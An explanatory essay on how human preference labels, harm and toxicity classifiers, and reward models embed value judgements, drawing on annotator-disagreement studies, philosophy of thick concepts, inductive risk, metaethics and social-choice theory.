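Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks, rather than individual disagreements, into three kinds. Some tasks, such as counting the words in a document, have one right answer, so when annotators disagree, someone has made a mistake. In others, such as naming the object in a photograph, guidelines can define the categories, but some cases remain ambiguous. Answers to a third kind, such as identifying sexist language, depend on the annotator's background and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll think developers should keep the disagreement on these tasks as information, though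 they add that some of the answers are still mistakes.

Kraus and Kroll's case study shows how hard it is to tell how many disagreements are mistakes. They asked 80 people whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and each person judged ten. Agreement was only 0.21, on the same kind of scale as in the sentence experiment. People may well have different ideas of what is subjective, but careless answers could produce the same figure. Kraus and Kroll had removed six people who failed an attention check, but this excludes only the most careless.

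A forced choice can also exaggerate a disagreement, because someone who picks A may find B acceptable too. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each response separately. The study used 107 prompts on topics where local backgrounds might matter, and three participants judged three responses to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that most of them accepted.

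This study doesn't establish why people accepted several responses. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses approved by a majority, so the 79% figure alone isn't evidence of shared views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Chua and colleagues found that some of the discarded responses reflected coherent local or practical points of view. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when the larger federation was formed. An annotator can know both dates and still disagree with a colleague about which one answers the question.

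### How a single score acts as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers fit one score to comparisons from people who want different things, the score ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of options, and a model that can give each option any score.

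In their example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 students are well off and 20 are poor, and the assistant has three possible responses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Response | Worth to each well-off student | Worth to each poor student | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
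|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| List of deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

Everyone prefers the essay tips to the deadlines, and 80% prefer them to the grant information, so the tips win 90% of their comparisons on average. The grant information wins 20% of its comparisons with each of the other two. It therefore gets the lowest fitted score, although it is worth the most on average.

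The poor students would make the same choices if the grant information were worth 4 points to each of them instead of 20, but its average worth would then be 1.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from such comparisons alone.

Annotators' mistakes cause less trouble than differences in their values. The same researchers prove that the fitted score ranks options by average worth if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets some mild conditions on its shape. A developer can therefore expect a sensible ranking if her annotators share one preference and sometimes misjudge it, but not if they belong to groups like the students.

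The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose 70 annotators rank A above B above C, and 30 rank B above C above A. A wins 70% of its comparisons. B wins 30% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 65%, so A comes first. If she adds a response D that everyone ranks just below C, and nobody changes how they rank the other three, A still wins 70%, but B's average rises to about 77% and B comes first.

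Standard reward models' scores also do little to show when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between two responses' scores could distinguish a pair that annotators strongly disagreed on from one they agreed on. Standard models did slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, ranking the disputed pair as more divisive 58–65% of the time.

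Such a range can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, one model that predicted ranges scored the harmful answer above the safe one 32.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of the range instead of the average reduced the rate to 13.4%, and the model judged helpfulness on harmless prompts just as accurately.

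To learn how strongly people feel, developers need more than comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that if people's scores for each response follow a bell curve, comparisons can't determine both the average and spread of those scores, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They show that asking two more questions about each response is enough. If 84% of people say a response exceeds a threshold of 0, and 16% say it exceeds a threshold of 2, the average and standard deviation are both about 1.

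A bell curve has only one peak, so it would fit poorly if 70 people loved a response and 30 hated it. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each possible rating its own probability and can represent both groups. The model still can't show whether the 30 have different values or have misunderstood the response. Even a correct average rating doesn't establish whether averaging is a fair way to combine what people want.

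### Preferences made up on the spot

So far we have assumed that every annotator has a preference for the comparison to reveal, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is generally true, citing decades of survey research in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that on some political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Other studies found that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". People may be building an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

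Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets where people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers compared the scores one annotator gave to two very similar items, and called them inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. The scores were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 cases in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so a gap could be reasonable. But even when two prompts meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

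For PRISM, they also classified 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same exchange.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
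| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't measure how common such answers are in general, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also involves judgement. For example, the researchers put the "Hello" scores in the first row because they thought the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about.

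The proposed remedy is to test answers before training on them. Developers would repeat some questions after a delay, reword others, reverse the order of the responses, and check whether an annotator takes similar positions on related items. They would discard or give less weight to answers that don't reflect a preference, and redesign questions whose wording sways people. Exact repeats alone are not enough, because an annotator who always picks the first response would pass them with 100% agreement. None of these checks can detect annotators who consistently interpret a word differently from each other. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable, and the developer would have to ask them what they meant.

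Defenders of preference data can reply that most of it is consistent. About 80% of the similar pairs in PRISM got consistent scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Scoring responses from 0 to 100 may also make people look less consistent than comparing them would, since someone can use the scale differently on different days and still prefer the same response.

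Another reply is that answers that vary can still be informative. If an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn that she weakly prefers it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for preferences made up on the spot. They object when she has no preference at all, or when her answers depend on wording and order that the model shouldn't learn from.

Defenders also expect inconsistencies to average out over many annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, consistency may not have made those ratings more accurate, or even higher. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so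 a strict annotator can look reliable only because of where the scale ends. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

A preference can also be worth counting even if the annotator formed it during the task. Someone who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss a celebrity may read two answers carefully and reach a view she would defend. A developer could show her the wording variants and her conflicting scores, ask which score she stands by, and ask again a month later. If she gives the same answer, the developer has learned what she thinks after reflection, which her earlier scores didn't reliably show.

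## Words and thresholds that mix fact and value

Suppose a developer's annotators have thought carefully about their answers and now give the same ones every time. She uses their labels to train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a chatbot's response is harmful. Some philosophers think she has made value choices even in producing this estimate, before she decides how heavily to penalise harm. They argue that people who call something "harmful" are evaluating it as well as describing it, and that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad a mistake would be.

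### Cruel, rude and violent

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel", "generous" and "rude" are standard examples. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because someone who calls an act wrong tells us little else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, uses "cruel" to argue against a sharp division between facts and values. If a parent asks about a teacher and hears that he is very cruel, she has heard a criticism, without anyone adding that he isn't a good man. But a historian can also write that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions, as an ordinary explanation of what happened.

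Dupré makes a similar point about "violent" in *Fact and Value*. He imagines a psychologist who defines a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. "Sam is violent" then only reports a count, but Sam's parents will take it as a criticism of Sam and probably of themselves. The psychologist could instead say that Sam scored 84 on the Smith–Jones physical assertiveness scale. Dupré answers that a bare number is no use to people who have to act on it, because they need to know whether 84 is high or low, and whether that is good or bad. The scale therefore matters to them only if it captures what they cared about when they used the word "violent".

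The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people could use such words without evaluating anything. He told a story about a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher called the blow rude, and the boy later agreed with a grin. Hare concluded that the boy had accepted the description without disapproving of the act. Putnam replied that the boy may well have thought rudeness was bad but that his classmate deserved it. "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying only because rudeness normally counts against an act.

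A more ambitious reply splits each thick concept into a description, which can be true or false, and an attitude towards whatever fits that description. "Cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering" plus "and that is wrong". If this worked for every such word, an engineer could train a classifier on the description and represent the attitude as a weight.

Putnam objects that nobody can describe what "cruel" applies to in purely factual terms. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually being cruel. Someone who deliberately keeps a gifted young person from ever using her talent may be very cruel, even if she never feels any obvious pain. Defining cruelty as "suffering inflicted without a good reason" doesn't solve the problem, because "good reason" is itself an evaluation. Putnam, who draws on John McDowell and Iris Murdoch, concludes that a person can't apply the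 word reliably unless she can at least imagine the point of view of someone who cares about cruelty, though she doesn't have to act on it.

A neural network can learn from thousands of labelled cases, without a definition, to label new ones much as people would, though it presumably disapproves of nothing. This doesn't make it a clear counterexample, because it learned from people who already had the point of view, and success on similar cases doesn't show that it could handle a different kind. A researcher could test this by training a classifier only on examples of physical cruelty and checking whether it recognises the case of the thwarted talent. Even if it did, she would have relied on a human judgement that the case was cruel to check its answer, so she still wouldn't have a value-free standard.

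People can also apply words whose values they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "lewd", a word many people find objectionable because they reject the sexual morality behind it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an overt sexual display can usually still tell what others would call lewd, and so could label pictures for a platform that bans lewdness. Whether a particular group of people would call a picture lewd is a factual question that a classifier can learn to answer, but the developer still has to choose the group.

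### What harm and toxicity labels record

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built a widely used toxicity classifier called Perspective. It defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether people are likely to leave is a prediction, which a researcher could test by counting how many do so after such comments. "Rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" are thick words, and "rude" is the one Hare and Putnam disagreed about. A comment can also fit one part of the definition and not the other. A politely worded claim that some group is inferior may drive people away, while old friends may insult each other for years without anyone leaving. If annotators give only a single label, the developer can't tell which part they were applying.

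Labeling can also differ across groups of speakers. In 2019 Maarten Sap and others found that classifiers trained on common datasets of offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect. Some annotators may have first misunderstood what the writer meant, a mistake a developer can correct by telling them the dialect. But others may have decided that it was unfair to judge one group by another group's manners, which is a change in how they evaluate the tweet.

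Dung notes in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that Anthropic's researchers chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" for the HH-RLHF data and left both to the judgement of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' labels often went against the principles that Buyl and colleagues tested, so they don't follow any obvious rule very closely. In PluriHarms, some annotators rated prompts as more harmful than other annotators did. These differences may not all be about values, but they show that the meaning of "harmful" in a dataset depends partly on who labelled it.

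A developer can rely less on thick words by asking narrower questions, as OpenAI did in its rule-based rewards. For example, she can ask whether a medical answer recommends more than the maximum daily dose instead of whether it is harmful. This makes the labels easier to check and moves more of the value judgment into the weights given to each question, where people can see it. However, a list of such questions covers only the dangers its writers thought of. When a new kind of response appears, they have to decide whether the list should cover it, which requires the idea of harm they were trying to replace. Developers can therefore separate out particular parts of a thick concept despite Putnam's objection, but the objection gives good reason to doubt that any list will be complete.

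### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures what its developers claim it measures. In 2025 Andrew Bean and others reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how developers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers.

Dupré's example of the assertiveness scale helps explain why some of these weaknesses aren't technical. Suppose a model scores 84% on a harmlessness benchmark, meaning that 84% of its responses contained nothing on a list of forbidden items. The benchmark's developers could say this is all they mean by "harmlessness". The score would then be a plain fact, but a hospital couldn't tell from it whether to use the model. If the developers say the score measures harmlessness in the ordinary sense, they have to defend their choice of items, partly on moral grounds.

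Evidence can help with that defence. A researcher could check whether models with higher scores lead fewer users to take dangerous doses of medicine. If they don't, the benchmark is a poor guide to at least one harm nearly everyone cares about. But if she judges the benchmark only by injuries, she has already decided to ignore humiliation. Someone who thinks humiliation is a serious harm can accept all her data and still reject her conclusion.

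The same problem can affect findings about how well a training method works. Dung describes someone who thinks long, nuanced answers help people more than users' ratings suggest, because such answers are rewarding but take effort to read. If she is right, a model trained on those ratings may be less helpful than its score implies, and human feedback may be less effective at making models helpful than researchers report. Researchers could test part of this by randomly giving people long or short answers and measuring what they understand a week later. If the long answers led to better understanding but less satisfaction, people could still disagree about which answers had been more helpful.

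### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. This argument from inductive risk would apply even if every word in a hypothesis were purely descriptive.

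Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A level of confidence that justifies selling the buckles may be far too low for the drug. Statisticians often use a significance level of 5%, at which a test rejects a true hypothesis about one time in 20, but Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

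For a classifier, one can calculate how the costs of mistakes should affect the decision. Let p be the probability that a response is harmful. If the developer flags it, she risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If she lets it through, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

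| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Response with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Let through |
| 3 | 0.25 | Flagged |
| 9 | 0.1 | Flagged |

Suppose 1,000 responses all score 0.3 and the classifier is calibrated, so about 300 of them are harmful. Flagging them all produces 700 false alarms, and letting them all through produces 300 misses. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should let the responses through. If a miss is nine times as bad, the 300 misses are as bad as 2,700 false alarms, and she should flag the responses, even though the classifier and its probabilities haven't changed.

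The formula treats all harmful responses as equally bad and does the same for false alarms. A developer could weight an insult and instructions for making a poison differently, which would mean a different threshold for each.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas extends Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of the toxic pollutant dioxin, or none, and later examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting too many borderline slides as cancer may lead to needless regulation, while counting too few may leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. Maine based weaker water standards on an industry-sponsored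 re-evaluation from the 1990s. Douglas argues that scientists reading uncertain slides should think about which mistake would be worse.

Annotators make similar decisions about borderline responses. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's responses are clearly harmful and another 10% are doubtful. A calibrated classifier will give an average probability of harm of 30% if the guidelines require annotators to mark doubtful responses as harmful, and 20% if they require the opposite. The developer may therefore have chosen between caution and permissiveness when she wrote the guidelines, even if she thinks she hasn't chosen yet.

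Douglas rejects a "direct" role for values when scientists interpret evidence, as *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* (2025) explains. A toxicologist may demand more evidence before she calls a chemical safe, but she can't count her hope that it is safe as evidence.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

These arguments oppose the value-free ideal, the view that scientists shouldn't use moral or political values to justify their findings, though they may use them to choose a topic or decide what to do with a result. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) supports the ideal on democratic grounds, arguing that experts who build their own values into their findings influence goals that elected institutions ought to set.

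Jeffrey (1956) argues in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists can follow the value-free ideal by reporting probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both. If she gives them the probability, each can weigh it against the consequences of a mistake. The developer of a harm classifier could likewise report a 0.3 probability of harm and let a school and a research laboratory set their own thresholds.

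Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answers that she needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he admits that the objection is one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also concedes that real science differs from his account, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

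Rudner's point still partly applies to the harm classifier. Suppose the developer checks 100 responses that scored 0.3 and finds that 30 are harmful. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.22 to 0.40. That is precise enough for customers with thresholds of 0.1 or 0.5, who would each make the same decision at any rate in the range, but not for a customer with a threshold of 0.25. If the developer checks 1,000 responses and finds 300 harmful, the range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.33, and that customer should flag responses that score 0.3. So the developer can't tell whether 100 checks are enough without knowing something about how bad mistakes would be for her customers. She still has to make a value judgement about how much testing to do, but no longer about which responses to block.

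Betz thinks the researcher can avoid relying on even this judgement by hedging. She could report that 30 of 100 responses were harmful and give the range of rates consistent with that result. If she were unsure of the range, she could weaken the claim further, until it was as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Betz takes as a model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its report authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

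Douglas objects that a scientist who estimates her uncertainty still has to decide whether the estimate is accurate enough, so estimating it only postpones the value judgement. Betz replies that she can always retreat to a claim that fully admits her ignorance and carries no practically important risk of error. This seems right, but she may have to give up a lot of information to do so. Almost any response could harm somebody, so "harm is possible" wouldn't help a customer choose which responses to block. Someone still has to decide when a safer statement has become too vague to be useful. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* makes the related objection that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims.

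Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply. Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) considers an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities. Dressel concludes that she doesn't have to make value judgements of a kind that would undermine the ideal, but that in some cases she should. Real developers have limited data and face deadlines, so they have fewer ways to avoid such judgements than she does.

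A chatbot also has to send or withhold each response within seconds, so somebody must set the threshold in advance. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the developer can leave that decision to the customer. This is an improvement if errors have different consequences for the two, but the customer then has to set the threshold.

Reporting probabilities doesn't help with thick concepts, and Betz says his argument doesn't address that criticism. Suppose ten annotators read each response, and for one kind of response three of the ten always object. If the developer labels a response harmful when most annotators object, a perfectly trained classifier will give this kind a probability of 0. If she labels it harmful when anyone objects, the classifier will give it 1. If she trains on the annotators' individual answers, it will give 0.3. All three classifiers would be calibrated, but they would report different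 "probabilities of harm" for the same response. A developer who publishes probabilities can leave the threshold to others, but she has still chosen what counts as harm, whose labels to use, and what to do with doubtful cases.

### Separating only the values in dispute

Even so, she may not need to remove every value judgement from her labels. Mazur, Marino and Becker argue in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that people settling a practical dispute need to separate only the blatant value judgements from the facts. Values that all sides share can stay mixed in, as can values too subtle to affect the decision. For example, people arguing over a nuclear power station need to separate the factual question of how many cancers its radiation will cause from the value judgement of how many to accept in return for the electricity. Both sides presumably agree that cancer is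 bad, so they don't need a neutral word for it.

Mazur tried this in a 1970s dispute over high-voltage power lines. Acting as a referee by letter, he asked Marino and Becker, who thought the lines might be dangerous, for factual claims, and passed these to experts who thought the lines were safe. Marino and Becker first claimed that the lines' electric fields "can cause biological effects" and that no likely effect could be shown to be harmless. The other experts objected that nobody could ever refute such claims. Marino and Becker then wrote a more specific list. They predicted that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress and other respects, and named measures such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

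Two of the other experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with, and a third suggested how to make it more precise. The exchange also showed that one expert had never held a view that Marino and Becker attributed to him. Mazur calls the attempt largely successful. But it was a single trial, and the experts who defended the lines then refused to debate the factual claims in public, partly because they thought doing so would give their critics credibility.

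For a harm classifier, this approach would save a lot of work. Nearly everyone agrees that a severe burn is bad, so the developer can ask annotators whether following a response would injure someone without worrying that "injure" mixes fact and value. People disagree about whether blasphemy is harmful, so she should give it a separate label and let customers choose its weight.

The main danger is that a value may seem shared only because the people who would dispute it weren't asked. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English might agree about which tweets are rude, and nothing in their labels would reveal a dispute. The developer can look for such cases by recruiting people from the groups the classifier will affect and comparing their labels with those she already has.

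Finding a dispute doesn't tell the developer how to resolve it. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives an AI system's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. If they are right, the developer can't justify her treatment of blasphemy just by counting annotators' votes.

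### Dung's argument about alignment research

Dung argues in a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed that research on AI alignment is more value-laden than most science. One reason is inductive risk. The field is young, so mistakes are likely, and companies and regulators may rely on its results to decide which models people can use. Often, wrongly concluding that a system is aligned would be worse than wrongly concluding that it isn't.

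His other reason is that the field depends on what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims. These are empirical claims about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. An example is "This training method makes models more harmless", which an experiment can test only after somebody has decided what counts as harmless.

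One reply is that researchers can make the claim conditional by writing, "If harmlessness is what these crowdworkers say it is, this method increases it." People who distrust the crowdworkers could accept that sentence and run the experiment again with other labels. Dung allows that this may be possible in principle but says researchers don't consistently do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies he discusses describes an assumption as ethical or normative. This is a small selection, and Dung says a comprehensive review would be needed to establish how common the practice is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which analyses 94 papers, also says researchers often don't specify what they mean by human values.

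The conditional form is a good reply to the claim that alignment research can't produce facts, since anyone can check whether the method raised the crowdworkers' scores. Values still enter when researchers choose which definitions of harmlessness to test. Listing every assumption would make their results unreadable, so Dung recommends that they state the important and controversial ones, and that ethics experts and citizens' panels examine these. (A citizens' panel is a large, representative group of people who hear from experts before discussing a question.) He would treat a panel's verdict as one consideration among several. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) gives a reason for caution, arguing that making scientists systematically align their value judgements with democratically endorsed values would have serious drawbacks.

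Researchers can also test how much a result depends on a disputed definition, as the developers of the office-task benchmark did with their rules for unauthorised changes. An alignment researcher could score the same responses under three rival definitions of harm. If her training method reduces harm under all three, people who disagree about the definition can still agree that the method works. If it reduces harm under only one, she should name that definition when she reports the result.

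## Whether evidence can settle the value choices that remain

Suppose a company has tested whether its chatbot should list warning signs when people ask about a headache. For every 100,000 people who ask, the list gets three more to hospital in time and makes 200 others worry for nothing. (The numbers are invented.) Two developers at the company accept these figures but disagree about whether to include the list.

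If both developers keep their weights fixed, more data about the list will not make them agree. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can still show that one developer is wrong or can only influence the developers' attitudes.

### Attitudes and the beliefs behind them

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. Two people disagree in interest when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. In a 1937 article, Stevenson argued that ethical disagreement is typically of this kind. On his view, a developer who calls the list good is expressing approval and encouraging her colleague to approve too, rather than reporting a property of the list. Philosophers call this view emotivism, and its modern descendants expressivism.

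Evidence still matters on this view, because people's attitudes depend partly on what they believe. If the opponent learns that the needless worry usually lasts a minute, he may come to favour the list. But Franco explains in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science* that Stevenson thought such a fact changes a person's attitude but does not entail the moral conclusion. Stevenson was building on G. E. Moore's argument that one can still sensibly ask whether a thing is good, whatever natural properties it has.

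In 1950, the philosopher of science Herbert Feigl applied a similar view to practical disputes. When people share an end, they can use science to work out how to reach it. When they disagree about ends, Feigl thought they might still disagree however much they knew, and would then have to rely on persuasion, compromise, separation or coercion. The two developers could keep arguing, agree on a shorter list, build two chatbots, or let their manager decide.

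Emotivism easily explains how the developers can agree on every figure and still disagree about the list, but it doesn't explain as easily why some ways of changing a person's mind are better than others. A frightening story about one patient might persuade the opponent as effectively as the trial results. An emotivist can disapprove of using frightening stories to persuade people, but on her own view her disapproval is one more attitude.

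People also reason with value judgements much as they do with factual ones. For example, someone might argue that frightening users for nothing is wrong, that if it is wrong then training a chatbot to do it is wrong, and therefore that training a chatbot to do it is wrong. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that someone who says only "if frightening users is wrong" isn't expressing disapproval of anything, so it is hard to see how emotivists can explain why the argument is valid. Expressivists have offered several replies, and philosophers still dispute whether any of them works.

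### Value judgements as hypotheses

In a passage Franco quotes, Matthew Brown complains that most philosophers of science assume some form of emotivism. In *Science and Moral Imagination* (2020), Brown follows the American pragmatist John Dewey in treating value judgements as hypotheses that people test by acting on them and living with the results.

Dewey illustrated the idea in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) with Charles Lamb's tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat, and they then build and burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey thought the story was absurd because nobody can sensibly value an end without considering what it takes to get it. Someone who writes objectives as weighted sums might answer that the house is just another outcome with its own weight. A pragmatist can reply that people often don't know their weights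 until they have had to give something up to get what they wanted.

The company could try the list for six months. Some of the results would test ordinary predictions, such as whether users stopped asking about headaches. But the developer who wanted the list might read the complaints from worried users and find them more troubling than she expected. She would have learned something about how much weight she gives to worry, even though her figure of 200 was right.

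One objection is that she needs some standard to judge the trial by, and the trial can't supply it. Pragmatists answer that scientists are in the same position, since they test one hypothesis while relying on others that they can test later. On this view, holding the weights fixed is a temporary step in an inquiry, and evidence can eventually bear on any of them.

This seems right about how one person can learn from experience, but it is less convincing when two people live with the same results and reach opposite verdicts. People also get used to things. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. If users accept needless worry after six months, that alone doesn't show that the weight was right.

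Peter Railton avoids this difficulty by asking what people would want if they knew more. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that clear fluids would help him more. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and circumstances would want the real Lonnie to drink those instead. Railton identifies a person's good with what this fully informed version would want for him. What the informed version would want depends on facts about the person, so evidence bears on it, even though nobody can consult that version. The company could approximate the informed view by talking to people who have had both a needless scare and a late diagnosis.

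Critics doubt that full information would lead to a single answer. A person who had vividly experienced every life open to her might become so unlike her present self that it is unclear why her new wishes should count. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding what counts as "full information" requires a value judgement from outside the theory. Gabriel adds that informed people can still want to harm themselves or others, if Hume was right that knowledge is compatible with any goal.

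Railton's account of Lonnie's good also covers only one person. For questions of morality, he gives equal weight to the informed interests of everyone affected. Many people would accept this rule for combining interests, but it still needs a defense.

### Combining what people want

The company might give up on finding out who is right and ask its staff to vote. Suppose three developers rank three versions of the answer.

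| Developer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full list | Short list | No list |
| Ben | Short list | No list | Full list |
| Carla | No list | Full list | Short list |

Carla puts the short list last because she thinks it would suggest that all other symptoms are harmless. Ana and Carla prefer the full list to the short one, Ana and Ben prefer the short list to none, and Ben and Carla prefer no list to the full one. Each developer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the company chooses, two of the three would prefer another option. Asking the developers again won't help, because the company already knows their rankings.

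Different voting rules can also produce different results from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second: C gets 25, B 24, A 20 | C, B, A |
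| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a circle, so the rule ignores the narrowest one, A over B | B, C, A |

Each rule picks a different winner, though all three are respectable and all use the same complete data.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule except dictatorship can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete and consistent ranking. It must rank A above B if everyone does, and its ranking of A against B must depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the last condition, which allows many different rules.

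Ordinary reward models in effect use Borda count, a voting rule in which the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are included. A losing response can therefore win once the developer adds a near copy that everyone ranks just below it. Language models often produce near copies, so Conitzer and colleagues think developers should care about voting rules whose results such copies can't change.

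Annotators may also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10 but expects two others to rate it 6. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median stays at 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But it would also stay at 6 if she sincerely rated the response 0 because it deeply offended her. Using the median therefore protects the result from exaggeration but makes it less sensitive to strong feelings.

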